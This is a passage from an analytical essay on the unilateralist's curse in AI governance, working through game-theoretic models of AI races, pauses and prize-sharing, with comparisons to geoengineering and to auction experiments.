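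British institutions disagree about AI legislation. The government's update on AI of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that China has followed its own approach to governance. Its rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post, but such rules govern products and reveal little about how dangerous Beijing thinks the next training run would be. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. This is a rival's account of China's motives, so it is weak evidence of what China believes.

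No government has published an estimate of V*, so researchers have to infer estimates from laws and speeches. These suggest substantial disagreement, but it could come from different beliefs about risk, different interests or different domestic politics. Experts also disagree about the facts, even though they can read the same international scientific reports. In the collection that includes Vaynman and Volpe's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could make the world more stable by shortening the period in which states are unsure of their rivals' abilities. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and invites disaster. Two governments could each rely on one of these experts in good faith and reach opposite decisions.

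### Deciders inside a state

The model treats each state as one actor, which is accurate only if one decision-maker chooses for the whole state. If a government leaves the choice to its companies, each capable company becomes a separate actor. Two states that each let three companies decide independently count as six actors, not two, which more than doubles the chance of a blunder in the example.

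A state can also reduce the risk by requiring more than one approval. Suppose a company and a regulator must both approve the step, and their errors are independent. Each wrongly approves 15.9% of the time, so both wrongly approve only 2.5% of the time. With two such states, each with one company, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is about 5%. The protection shrinks if the regulator relies on the company's own tests and disappears if their errors are identical.

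The United States is closer to letting companies decide. Five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Trump favours "tremendous self-regulation". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that companies can slow down on their own when they think their models are unsafe, according to CoinGape's *President Trump Says US Will Not Stifle AI Growth as Industry Expands*.

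Some companies slowed down in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), after the attack on Hugging Face the company paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards good results) until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

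On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. He did not dismiss the risk, but disagreed over whether companies needed to act together or could each be trusted to stop when necessary.

Under the model, voluntary pauses protect the world only if every company that could take the harmful step stops. OpenAI's two-week pause did not bind Meta, and no American policy required Meta to pause. But the episode fits the curse imperfectly, because the companies that paused were responding partly to problems in their own systems, which they knew more about than their rivals did. A competitor with better-behaved systems might reasonably have continued. Commercial motives may also have influenced every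 side, and Garekar reports that Trump's allies call the warnings self-serving. No one knows whether the training that continued had a negative V*.

### Armstrong's reply

In his 2016 reply to the founding paper, Armstrong accepts its argument but doubts that the curse usually does much damage in practice. He thinks it very unlikely that one city would start cooling the planet over the rest of the world's objections, even though that would be cheap. Countries dealing with pollution, for example, hold long, tedious negotiations until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept the result. Countries built the institutions for these negotiations to solve coordination problems, but negotiators also have to share information and their estimates of the benefits, which corrects the most optimistic estimate before anyone acts on it.

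Armstrong makes a similar point about procedures within a country, that an optimistic mistake early in a long process does little harm if somebody will check it. In one example, a researcher using computer screening finds a promising malaria drug and signs of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, even though many competitors are screening molecules too, because later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers.

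He makes exceptions for tail risks (small probabilities of extreme harm), areas with too little regulation, and new technologies. He thinks future AI, though not the AI of 2016, falls under all three, so he concludes that it requires extra caution.

Armstrong's account of tail risks holds up well. Disasters of this kind are rare, so there is little data, and he expects people to reach very different views depending on which theory they prefer. The curse grows with the spread of their estimates. The gap between Amodei's warnings and Trump's confidence that the feared events "won't happen" fits this account. Armstrong also describes how scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their work with internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. These methods were designed for ordinary research. American reliance on companies to check themselves has the same weakness.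 The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported.

The claim about regulation needs more qualification ten years later. Armstrong's example is leaded petrol, which companies introduced in the 1920s when governments had little ability to control pollution. AI is no longer that unregulated. Europe has a dedicated law, China regulates AI services, and Trump points out that the Justice Department and the FBI can already enforce existing laws. But most of these rules cover products and the people who misuse them. A company barred from selling a harmful service may still not need permission to start a larger training run or automate more of its research. Some of the four decisions are therefore much closer to Armstrong's exception than others.

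His view of new technologies fits open weights least well. He thinks large technology companies need to worry most about the curse, because they can reach so many people at once that a harmful but popular product may be impossible to regulate away. He thinks small companies need to worry less, since governments can deal with their products later. That distinction doesn't hold for published weights, because a small company's release is as permanent as a large one's. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet any of them could make such a release.

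International negotiation has started, but it does not yet meet the requirements of Armstrong's mechanism, in which governments compare their estimates before they act and are willing to change their minds. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which covers what has already gone wrong. But Trump said that he and Xi had not spent very long on the subject and that he preferred not to combine the two countries' efforts because America was ahead, Antena 3 reported.

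Armstrong observes that institutions adapt to past problems to prevent them from recurring. Garekar similarly thinks significant AI safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. Learning from incidents may be adequate for deployments that a government can withdraw, and the company pauses after the Hugging Face attack are a modest example of it. It would come too late if the first serious consequence of releasing a model's weights were a catastrophe.

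## When states differ in interests rather than in judgment

A government may take a harmful step because it overestimates the benefit to the world, as in the original model. It may also judge the harm correctly but act anyway because it expects a private gain that the rest of the world would not share. Better evidence can correct an overestimate, but it does not remove a private gain and can make a state with a large one more willing to act.

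### Adding a private gain

The simple model needs only one change. Suppose a state gains b from acting, and this gain comes at other states' expense, as a military lead does, so V* stays the same. The state now acts if its estimate of V* plus b is above zero. The chance of this is

p = 1 − F(−V* − b)

The table gives results for V* = −1 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, five states average their estimates and each relies on the average. These are original calculations, not results from the founding paper.

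| Private gain b | One state acts | At least one of two acts | At least one of five acts | A state acts on the average of five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 29.2% | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 52.2% | 84.2% | 13.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 90.5% | 99.7% | 86.8% |

With a gain of 1, the state's advantage equals the harm to the world. The state acts half the time, and at least one of two such states acts 75% of the time. A gain of 0.5 is too small to justify the step, but it nearly doubles the chance that a single state acts, because a smaller overestimate is enough to make it act.

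Pooling evidence makes a state with a gain of 0.5 much more cautious, but it raises the chance that a state with a gain of 1.5 acts from 69% to 87%. Acting leaves the second state 0.5 better off, so it would hold back only if it overestimated the harm, which pooling makes less likely. With perfect evidence it would always act.

If all five states have a gain of 1.5, pooling still reduces the chance that at least one state acts, from 99.7% to 86.8%, because they then rely on one estimate instead of five. If only one state has this gain and the other four have none, pooling slightly raises the chance, from 84.5% to 86.8%.

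The gain can be small in absolute terms if a government counts only part of the harm, as one that answers to its own citizens may. If it counts a fifth of V*, a gain of 0.3 affects its decision as much as a gain of 1.5 would if it counted all of V*.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

One might expect two rivals to slow down as the technology they are racing towards looks more dangerous. In the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan argues that they would not. In his model, two states compete to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human cognitive work. Let A be the value of a working AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the chance that it is safe, D the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, and S the share of A that goes to the state that comes second. The payoffs are

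Leading: (1 − S)qA − (1 − q)D − I

Following: SqA − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, appears in both lines, because an unsafe AGI ruins both states whoever deploys it. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead as soon as A exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)q)

This threshold does not depend on D. But deployment has a positive expected value for the state only if A exceeds

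(I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A state in this region deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, AGI is safe 80% of the time, the second state gets nothing and each state loses 20 in a catastrophe. Under Tan's formulas, a state would rather lead than follow once A exceeds 1.25, but it breaks even only when A reaches 6.25. If each state loses 100 in a catastrophe, the break-even point rises to 26.25, but a state still prefers to lead once A exceeds 1.25. A planner who counted both states' losses would wait until A reached 11.25 in the first case and 51.25 in the second.

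The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first expects to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The two cases differ only in whether holding back avoids the disaster, and his formula for the nuclear case is his break-even formula for AGI with S set to zero.

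Tan's comparison also omits the payoff if both states wait, although in his model q rises with time spent on safety research. If each state thought the other might wait, D would matter again. The cancellation therefore applies to a race that neither side believes it can stop, and it does not show that states could never agree to stop one.

Both states may know the risk, agree on it and deploy anyway, so the cancellation requires no misjudgment. Tan uses the name "unilateralist's curse" only for a variant in which each state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. The incentive to lead then rises by D times the difference between the chances of safety that a state assigns to itself and to its rival. In the example, if a state puts its own chance at 80% and its rival's at 70%, this adds 2, twice the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing.

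At least one of the two states must be wrong in this variant, because they cannot each be safer than the other. The error is about the rival's competence, not V*. The states might correct it by showing each other their safety work, but that would not help with the cancellation.

Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race. It might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect the decision to lead. If each state trusts its own safety work more, the disaster would speed up the race. This prediction conflicts with Armstrong's view that institutions adapt to prevent past problems from recurring. Tan allows, however, that a disaster could help if it led regulators to change the payoffs.

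### Liability and prize-sharing

One of Tan's remedies is liability. A state or company would have to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying, and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader risks the deposit, so it does not cancel out. Tan calculates that a deposit of 2D would make a state as cautious as the planner, since it would then face both states' losses.

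He concedes that no government or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still help. The required sum may also be smaller than he calculates. His formula multiplies the deposit by the chance of a catastrophe, as if the state lost its money only when one occurred, but in his text the state forfeits the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 8 rather than 40 would be enough in the example where D is 20. The harder problem for states is that somebody has to hold the money and refuse to return it, and no existing authority could do this to the United States or China.

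The other remedy is to share the prize. If the second state received half of A, neither state would have any reason to hurry. In the example, the second state's share must be about 44% for the states to be as cautious as the planner, or 49% if the loss from a catastrophe is 100. Tan draws on the windfall clause, a proposal that developers commit in advance to distributing extraordinary profits from AI.

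Such a promise is hard to believe under his assumptions. He supposes that the first state to deploy a safe AGI dominates its rival militarily, politically and economically, so nothing would force it to keep the promise. Prize-sharing looks more plausible if the lead is smaller and the two states still need each other afterwards.

Tan argues that monitoring a rival's progress helps only for part of the race. A state that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful. Near the end, a state that sees it is behind may deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to avoid defeat. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

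### When pausing pays

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation reached a more hopeful result in 2025. As Tan summarises it, their model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, it becomes a coordination game. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither state gains by racing while the other holds back. Tan says the results differ because the RAND model describes states that have yet to choose whether to race, while his describes states already racing.

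Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a pause can be in a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually all economically relevant fields). Readers can check the algebra themselves, but the choice of inputs deserves more scrutiny.

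Two states each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on how far one leads the other, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and the harm C from losing control of it. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 3 means losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good. A state that races is faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has no such risk.

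The 15% is an assumption based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as permanent loss of control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These are beliefs about advanced AI in general, not about the extra danger from one state's decision to race, so 15% is little more than a reasonable placeholder.

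Applying their formulas to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (0.1 on their scale) shows why pausing can be in a state's interest. If both race, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses alone, its chance of winning drops to 18%, but the risk falls only to 12%, because the racing state will probably win. If both pause, each still wins half the time and the risk is zero. In Tan's model, D cancelled out because holding back did not make a catastrophe less likely. Here it does, especially if the rival also holds back.

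Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects of the other. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the trailing state races to overtake it. The table, also calculated from their formulas, shows how large C must be for evenly matched states to move between Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

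| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

A mutual pause can hold only if states see losing control as at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, it must see losing control as almost nine times as bad. Pausing is easier when the prize is smaller or the technology is more uncertain.

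If one state has a large enough lead to win 88% of the races in which both make the same choice, Subversion appears when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. This case may be the most relevant to the United States and China if the American lead in computing power grows. The leader would have good reason to slow down and the follower would not, and officials in the leader's own government could easily see its restraint as a mistake.

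These thresholds depend on what each state believes about the risk. If the risk from racing is 5% rather than 15%, a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable only when C exceeds 2.9. At a 30% risk, the threshold is 0.6. Two governments with identical interests could therefore disagree about whether to pause purely because they read the evidence differently. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same beliefs in their model and leave differing beliefs to future work.

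The model also makes pausing look better than it probably is. In the model, a paused programme is perfectly safe and may still win the race, so a moratorium ends with somebody building a safe superintelligence. In reality, a pause might end with safety problems still unsolved, or with a third state ahead. Roussel and colleagues expect adding more states to shrink the range in which pausing is rational.

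They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, which would move the world towards Trust or Safe Harmony. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and 61% of Americans polled that year said AI threatens humanity's future. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

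Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it mixes public opinion with government policy. The paper also cites an American executive order of October 2023 on AI safety, but a later administration rescinded earlier AI directives in 2025. The company pauses and the US–China dialogue of 2026 suggest more concern, not less. Concern has probably grown, but it is unknown whether the governments that matter most put C above any of these thresholds.

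### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

A state can also launch the founding paper's aerosol programme without making a mistake. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, imagines a future in which melting ice threatens to flood Bangladesh or heat damages Indian agriculture. A country in that position may want much more cooling than others do and may be right about its own interests. He puts the cost of offsetting this century's projected warming at around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford.

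A free rider is a country that leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone, such as cutting emissions. Weitzman calls the opposite a free driver, a country that provides too much of something cheap because it wants more than the others do. If each country i prefers to cool the planet by x_i, and nobody can easily reverse another's cooling, the world gets the highest x_i. As in the curse, the outcome depends on the highest of several numbers. But here the numbers are preferences rather than estimates, so averaging them does not reveal a true value that the most extreme country has missed.

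Suppose five countries with equal populations prefer cooling levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Without rules, the world gets 10, and four of the five get more cooling than they want. To find the best level, Weitzman assigns a penalty of λ to each unit of excess cooling and 1 − λ to each unit of missing cooling, for each country. He somewhat arbitrarily sets λ at three quarters, so a unit of excess counts three times as much as a missing unit. The best level in this example is then 1, with a total penalty of 3.75, compared with 25.5 at level 10.

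Weitzman proves that a voting rule can reach the best level. Raising the amount of cooling requires at least a share λ of the votes, and lowering it requires at least 1 − λ. With λ at three quarters, the countries in the example would move from 0 to 1, since four of five prefer it. They would not move from 1 to 2, because only three would vote for that. Nor would they return to 0, because only one in five would vote for it and lowering the level takes a quarter of the votes. The country that wants 10 would have no more influence if it wanted 100, since only the number of votes on each side counts.

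He proposes an international assembly for geoengineering, with votes proportional to population and separate bodies to enforce its decisions and settle disputes. One attraction of the scheme is that it avoids the need to agree on who pays, which makes emissions treaties so hard.

Weitzman calls his own proposal naive. Binding international votes have few precedents, and the proof assumes that all countries weigh too much against too little in the same proportion. The rule would also have to work even if the most determined country refused to obey when overruled. It may still be easier to design than a remedy for the curse, because countries only have to report what they want, not what they know.

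Laboratory experiments provide some support for the theory. Tavoni (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, reports a game he designed with Anna Lou Abatayo and other colleagues. A common project could help or harm a player, depending on how much of it the players produced. They produced more than was best for the group, which lowered total earnings. When players could also counteract one another's efforts, losses became heavy, earnings became more unequal, and groups with several players did worse than pairs.

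Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*. In the earlier game, total cooling was the sum of everyone's efforts. Cherry and colleagues also tried a version in which only the largest effort counted, which is closer to Weitzman's model, and gave players unequal resources. The inefficiency persisted, but free driving was on average less extreme than the theory predicts.

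Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues tested a counterpart to prize-sharing in these games by letting players pay one another to hold back. In theory, these payments should restore efficiency, but they had only a modest effect, especially in larger groups. A structured framework for the payments worked better than informal deals between pairs. The result is a small reason for caution about Tan's remedy, since players with a referee and enforceable payments still struggled with a much easier version of the problem.

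Joshua Horton, who studies the politics of geoengineering, argued in 2011 that unilateral deployment is largely a myth. A programme's success would depend on whether other countries were running their own, so deployment without coordination would be ineffective. Countries that objected could also counteract the cooling, for example by releasing fluorocarbon gases, which warm the planet, or by using soot to make it reflect less sunlight. A government that foresaw this would negotiate before deploying.

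Horton and Weitzman disagree mainly about how easily others could undo the cooling, which Weitzman assumes would be hard. The experiments suggest that even if it were easy, the threat of undoing it might not be enough to produce cooperation, because players who could counteract one another fared worse. But governments have more time and better diplomats than laboratory players, and Armstrong's similar argument about pollution treaties rests on decades of real negotiation.

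The comparison with AI again works best for releasing model weights, which costs a state almost nothing once its developers have trained the model. Frontier training runs are too expensive for most states to become free drivers. The two cases also differ because one country's cooling of the planet gives others less reason to add their own, while one state's deployment of a powerful AI system usually gives its rival more reason to deploy one too. Weitzman designed his vote to follow countries' preferences as they change, but his model leaves out cases where one country's action changes another's preferences.

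### Competition or disagreement

People who worry about an AI race disagree about how much of it comes from competition and how much from differing estimates of the risk. In May 2025 Matthew Barnett argued for the second explanation in a comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a society chooses between faster growth and a one-time risk of extinction. Barnett pointed out that extinction would kill the developers too, and that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would reach far beyond the company that built it. He argued that each developer therefore already weighs much of what society should weigh, and that developers seem to be racing because they make different assumptions about how much growth matters and how quickly the danger rises.

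Carl Shulman, who wrote an early model of AI races with Armstrong and Bostrom, replied that power and relative position matter more than shared prosperity. A company that falls a few months behind may lose its profits, and states fear how a rival would use AI against them. Each developer reasons that a disaster caused by a competitor would be just as deadly, so it counts only the small risk it adds. Its competitors then do the same, starting from the higher level of risk. Shulman added that "epistemic variation makes it all worse", because the least worried developer raises the level of risk that everyone else starts from.

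Barnett answered that the unilateralist's curse is mainly a concern when a project's true value is negative, and that vetoes can be just as unwise when they block good projects. People who go ahead simply assign a lower probability to extinction or give more weight to the benefits, which he called an "ordinary disagreement over facts and values".

He is right about values. If a government accepts a risk because it cares more about economic growth, evidence may not change its mind. But in the founding model, the curse comes from ordinary disagreement about facts among honest and reasonable actors, and it does harm because any one of them can decide for everyone. His stronger point is that this matters only if V*, the true value of the action, is negative, which he doubts for AI at its current pace.

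Shulman then narrowed his claim. He thought that company leaders who expected to build AGI would like a year or two for safety work before the most dangerous stage, and that the American and Chinese governments would too if they saw evidence of AI misbehaving, but that rivalry would stop them from taking it. He did not think that most governments or companies wanted to ban AI indefinitely, even those that put the risk of disaster above 10%. Barnett accepted that competition speeds up AI development somewhat, but not that the best pace for society is much slower than the actual one. He also pointed to forces that slow development, such as export controls and regulation, which bring politicians credit while the whole world shares the downsides.

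Barnett suggested that if companies privately wanted everyone to slow down, they would be lobbying for international limits while moving as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying in 2025. Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which included international cooperation and won Altman's support, comes close to what Barnett said was missing. But the companies had just discovered serious problems in their own systems, so it is unclear whether they had wanted restraint all along, as Shulman thought, or had raised their estimates of the risk, as Barnett's account would allow.

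Shulman and another commenter, Larks, also disagreed about what happens if one country pauses alone. Larks suggested that the other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, feel less pressure and pause as well, or slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought all of these possible but expected the gap to narrow on average, leaving less time for safety work when it mattered most. He added that governments would need to be much more convinced of the risk to stop despite foreign competition than to restrain their own companies without it. The difference between 1.6 and 8.9 in Roussel and colleagues' model reflects much the same idea.

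### Telling the causes apart

The practical difference is that a state that has merely overestimated V* would stop if it accepted the other states' evidence, while a state with different interests might continue. Rotblat, who left Los Alamos on learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, is a close example of the first. Weitzman's free driver would continue, because it already knows how the cooling will affect others. In the calculations above, a state with a private gain of 0.5 would stop if the evidence were good enough, but one with a gain of 1.5 would not.

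A state in Tan's race would also fail the test, even though it may want the technology no more than its rivals do. It already accepts their evidence about the danger and would stop only if they stopped too. Better risk assessments would not change its decision, but an agreement in which its rivals credibly commit to stopping might.

Private gain and error are often hard to separate because gain can cause error. A government that expects to benefit has a reason to play down the risk and may come to believe its own account. Shulman says that self-serving bias helps developers to see their competitors as equally or more dangerous. Suppose a gain of 0.5 also leads a state to overestimate V* by 0.5 on average. It would then act half the time, as often as an unbiased state with a gain of 1. If it instead accepted the average of five unbiased estimates, it would act only 13% of the time. Outsiders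 might think such a state cannot be persuaded, although most of the danger comes from its bias.

A government's conditions for stopping are better evidence of why it continues than its statements about the risk. A government that has misjudged the danger should respond to convincing test results, while one that fears its rival will also want proof that the rival has stopped. Trump was reluctant to combine efforts with China because America was ahead, which suggests that he values the lead itself and would want more than test results. But this rests on a few remarks to reporters, which are weak evidence of what his government would do if its own scientists told it to stop.

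## Discounting one's own optimism without any agreement

A government whose only mistake is overestimating a step's value can correct part of that mistake alone, before seeing any other state's evidence. Bostrom and colleagues compare this correction to bid shading, in which a careful bidder offers less than its own estimate.

A government's choice matters only if no other state takes the step, so it should judge the step's value assuming no other state is willing to take it. In that case every other state has formed a lower estimate, and the government's own is probably too high.

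### The conditional estimate

Suppose there are N actors and one of them has a raw estimate of x. Let p(V) be the prior, meaning how likely each possible value V seemed before anyone studied the step, and let f be the probability density of the errors. If x is the highest estimate, the probability of each V is proportional to

p(V) × f(x − V) × F(x − V)^(N−1)

The last term is the chance that all the other estimates fall below x if the true value is V. It shrinks as V rises, so it moves probability towards lower values of V. The conditional estimate is the average of V under this adjusted distribution.

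In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the prior and the errors are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone state with a raw estimate of 1 should expect a true value of 0.5, because the prior pulls its estimate halfway back to zero. If there are two states and the other's estimate is lower, the expected value drops to 0.27. With a raw estimate of 0.3, a lone state should expect 0.15, but the more optimistic of two states should expect −0.14 and therefore hold back.

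Bostrom and colleagues apply this reasoning by raising the threshold for acting. Each actor takes the step only if its raw estimate exceeds the margin that gives the group the best result on average, which is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The table shows the chance that at least one state acts, with and without the raised threshold. Apart from 0.54 and 1, the figures in this discussion of the threshold are original calculations.

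| True value V* | Two states, raw estimates | Two states, threshold 0.54 | Four states, raw estimates | Four states, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| −0.5 | 52.2% | 27.6% | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| +0.5 | 90.5% | 73.4% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| +1 | 97.5% | 89.6% | 99.9% | 93.8% |

With two states, discounting lowers the chance of the harmful step at V* = −1 from 29.2% to about 12%, and the chance of the good step at V* = +1 from 97.5% to about 90%. The chance of taking a modestly good step falls by more. Averaged over the prior, the gain per step rises from 0.28 to 0.31. The two states would gain 0.33 if they could pool their estimates, so discounting achieves more than half of the possible improvement without any communication.

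A state that raises its threshold may still take the step. Armstrong makes the same point about large technology companies in his 2016 reply, where he says they may still go ahead but should not rely on their first naive judgment.

### What each state has to know

The figures of 0.54 and 1 hold only if every actor knows the prior and the spread of the errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others use the same threshold. If half the variance of the errors is shared, a rival's refusal contains less new information, and the threshold for two states falls to 0.39. If steps of this kind have a true value of −0.5 on average instead of 0, even a lone state should demand an estimate above 0.5, and each of two states should demand 0.89.

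The right margin also depends on the other state's caution. If the other state follows its raw estimate, its refusal is a stronger warning, and the careful state should require an estimate above 0.84 before acting. Even then, the chance of a harmful step at V* = −1 falls only to 18.6%, because the careless state alone would take it 15.9% of the time. A government that adopts the correction alone therefore cannot get most of the benefit.

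*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that an actor should distrust its own good impression if nobody else acts. It also describes a regress that seems to undermine this argument. The others will have reasoned the same way and not acted regardless of what they saw, so their inaction is no evidence against acting, and the actor should follow its own impression after all.

The solution is for each actor to follow a good impression only some of the time, which makes the others' inaction partly informative. Suppose 15 actors would each act on even odds, and each gets a good or bad impression that is right 75% of the time. Each then acts on a good impression about 15% of the time. On the post's formulas, when a step is harmful, at least one of them takes it about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if all follow their impressions. They also miss about 18% of good steps. A majority vote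 would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

In the founding paper's example, estimates can take any value, so a threshold achieves the same result without randomizing. Armstrong (2012) proved in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* that the best strategy all actors can share without communicating is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no actor can improve the result by departing from it alone. His proof assumes that the actors value every outcome identically and are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence. The United States and China meet neither condition, and a state that would gain privately from acting would have a reason to lower its threshold.

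### Aumann's theorem and two governments

Rational actors might not need to discount their own optimism if they stopped disagreeing. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people must hold the same conclusion if they start from the same prior, update it rationally on whatever evidence each has seen, and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This holds even if they have never shown each other their evidence, because each can treat the other's conclusion as a summary of evidence that they would have read in the same way.

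If governments met the theorem's conditions, they would all reach the same estimate, and none would act alone on an outlying one. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to practical disagreements, and they single out its assumption of identical priors as a problem. Suppose one government thinks a typical new technology of this kind has a true value of 0, and another thinks −0.5. Both see the same evidence, which gives a raw estimate of 0.3. The first concludes that the step is worth 0.15 and the second that it is worth −0.10. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and sharing evidence cannot settle their disagreement because they already have the same evidence.

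Governments seem likely to have different priors about frontier AI, since nobody has observed the outcomes that matter most. If one government expects new technologies to turn out well and another expects rivals to misuse them, the two can read the same safety report and disagree for years.

Secrecy also limits how well the theorem applies, because the theorem requires governments to report their conclusions honestly and they have reasons not to. A state that is behind may exaggerate the danger to slow the leader, while a leader may play it down to avoid regulation. If each suspects the other of this, neither can learn what the other believes from its public statements. Some evidence is also hard to share safely, since details of how a model attacked a network may convince a rival that the danger is real but also help it build the same capability.

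Differing priors are a weaker reason to expect the curse than they might seem. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an actor can learn from others' refusals without sharing their priors, especially if the others' impressions are usually accurate. The actor needs only some idea of what those refusals indicate.

### Whether people make the correction

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the full calculation is too hard for most real decision-makers, who seldom have a single number for the value of each option. Auction experiments test a simpler version, in which people bid real money for something worth the same to every bidder.

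In the experiments that John Kagel and Dan Levin designed, each item's value was random, and every bidder got a private signal within a known distance of it. The highest bidder paid the bid and kept the difference. After each auction, all the bidders saw the bids, the signals and the true value, and anyone who ran out of money had to stop. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel 2003) reports that in beginners' first nine auctions, after two or three practice rounds, winners lost $2.57 on average, when fully rational bidding would have earned $1.90. About 82% of winning bids were higher than the item's expected value for someone who knew they had the highest signal, and 41% of the bidders went bankrupt.

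More experienced bidders did better, but only in small groups. With three or four bidders, they earned $4.32 per auction, against a predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven, Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found the loss that Thaler described. The same people bid more aggressively in these larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously. Kagel infers that people learn what works in one setting without learning the principle behind it. If the same is true of governments, two that had learned to be careful with each other might not become more careful when published model weights let a dozen others act.

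Another game, Acquiring a Company, isolates the mistake. A buyer bids for a company that is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller. Only the seller knows its value, and the seller accepts any bid that matches or exceeds it. Acceptance is bad news for the buyer because it rules out the values above the bid. A buyer who ignores this bids as if the company had its average value, just as a unilateralist may ignore what the others' refusals imply.

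In *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015) had students at Purdue University bid for a company whose seller was played by a computer. The company had five possible values in the easy version and a hundred in the difficult one. In the easy version the best bid was 60, but a buyer who ignored what the seller's acceptance implied about the company's value would bid 90. Students working alone did not improve significantly, even though they saw the company's value after every round. They made the best bid 35.6% of the time in the first six rounds and 35.4% at the end. In the difficult version, 70% of their early bids and 68% of their late ones were amounts that lose money on average.

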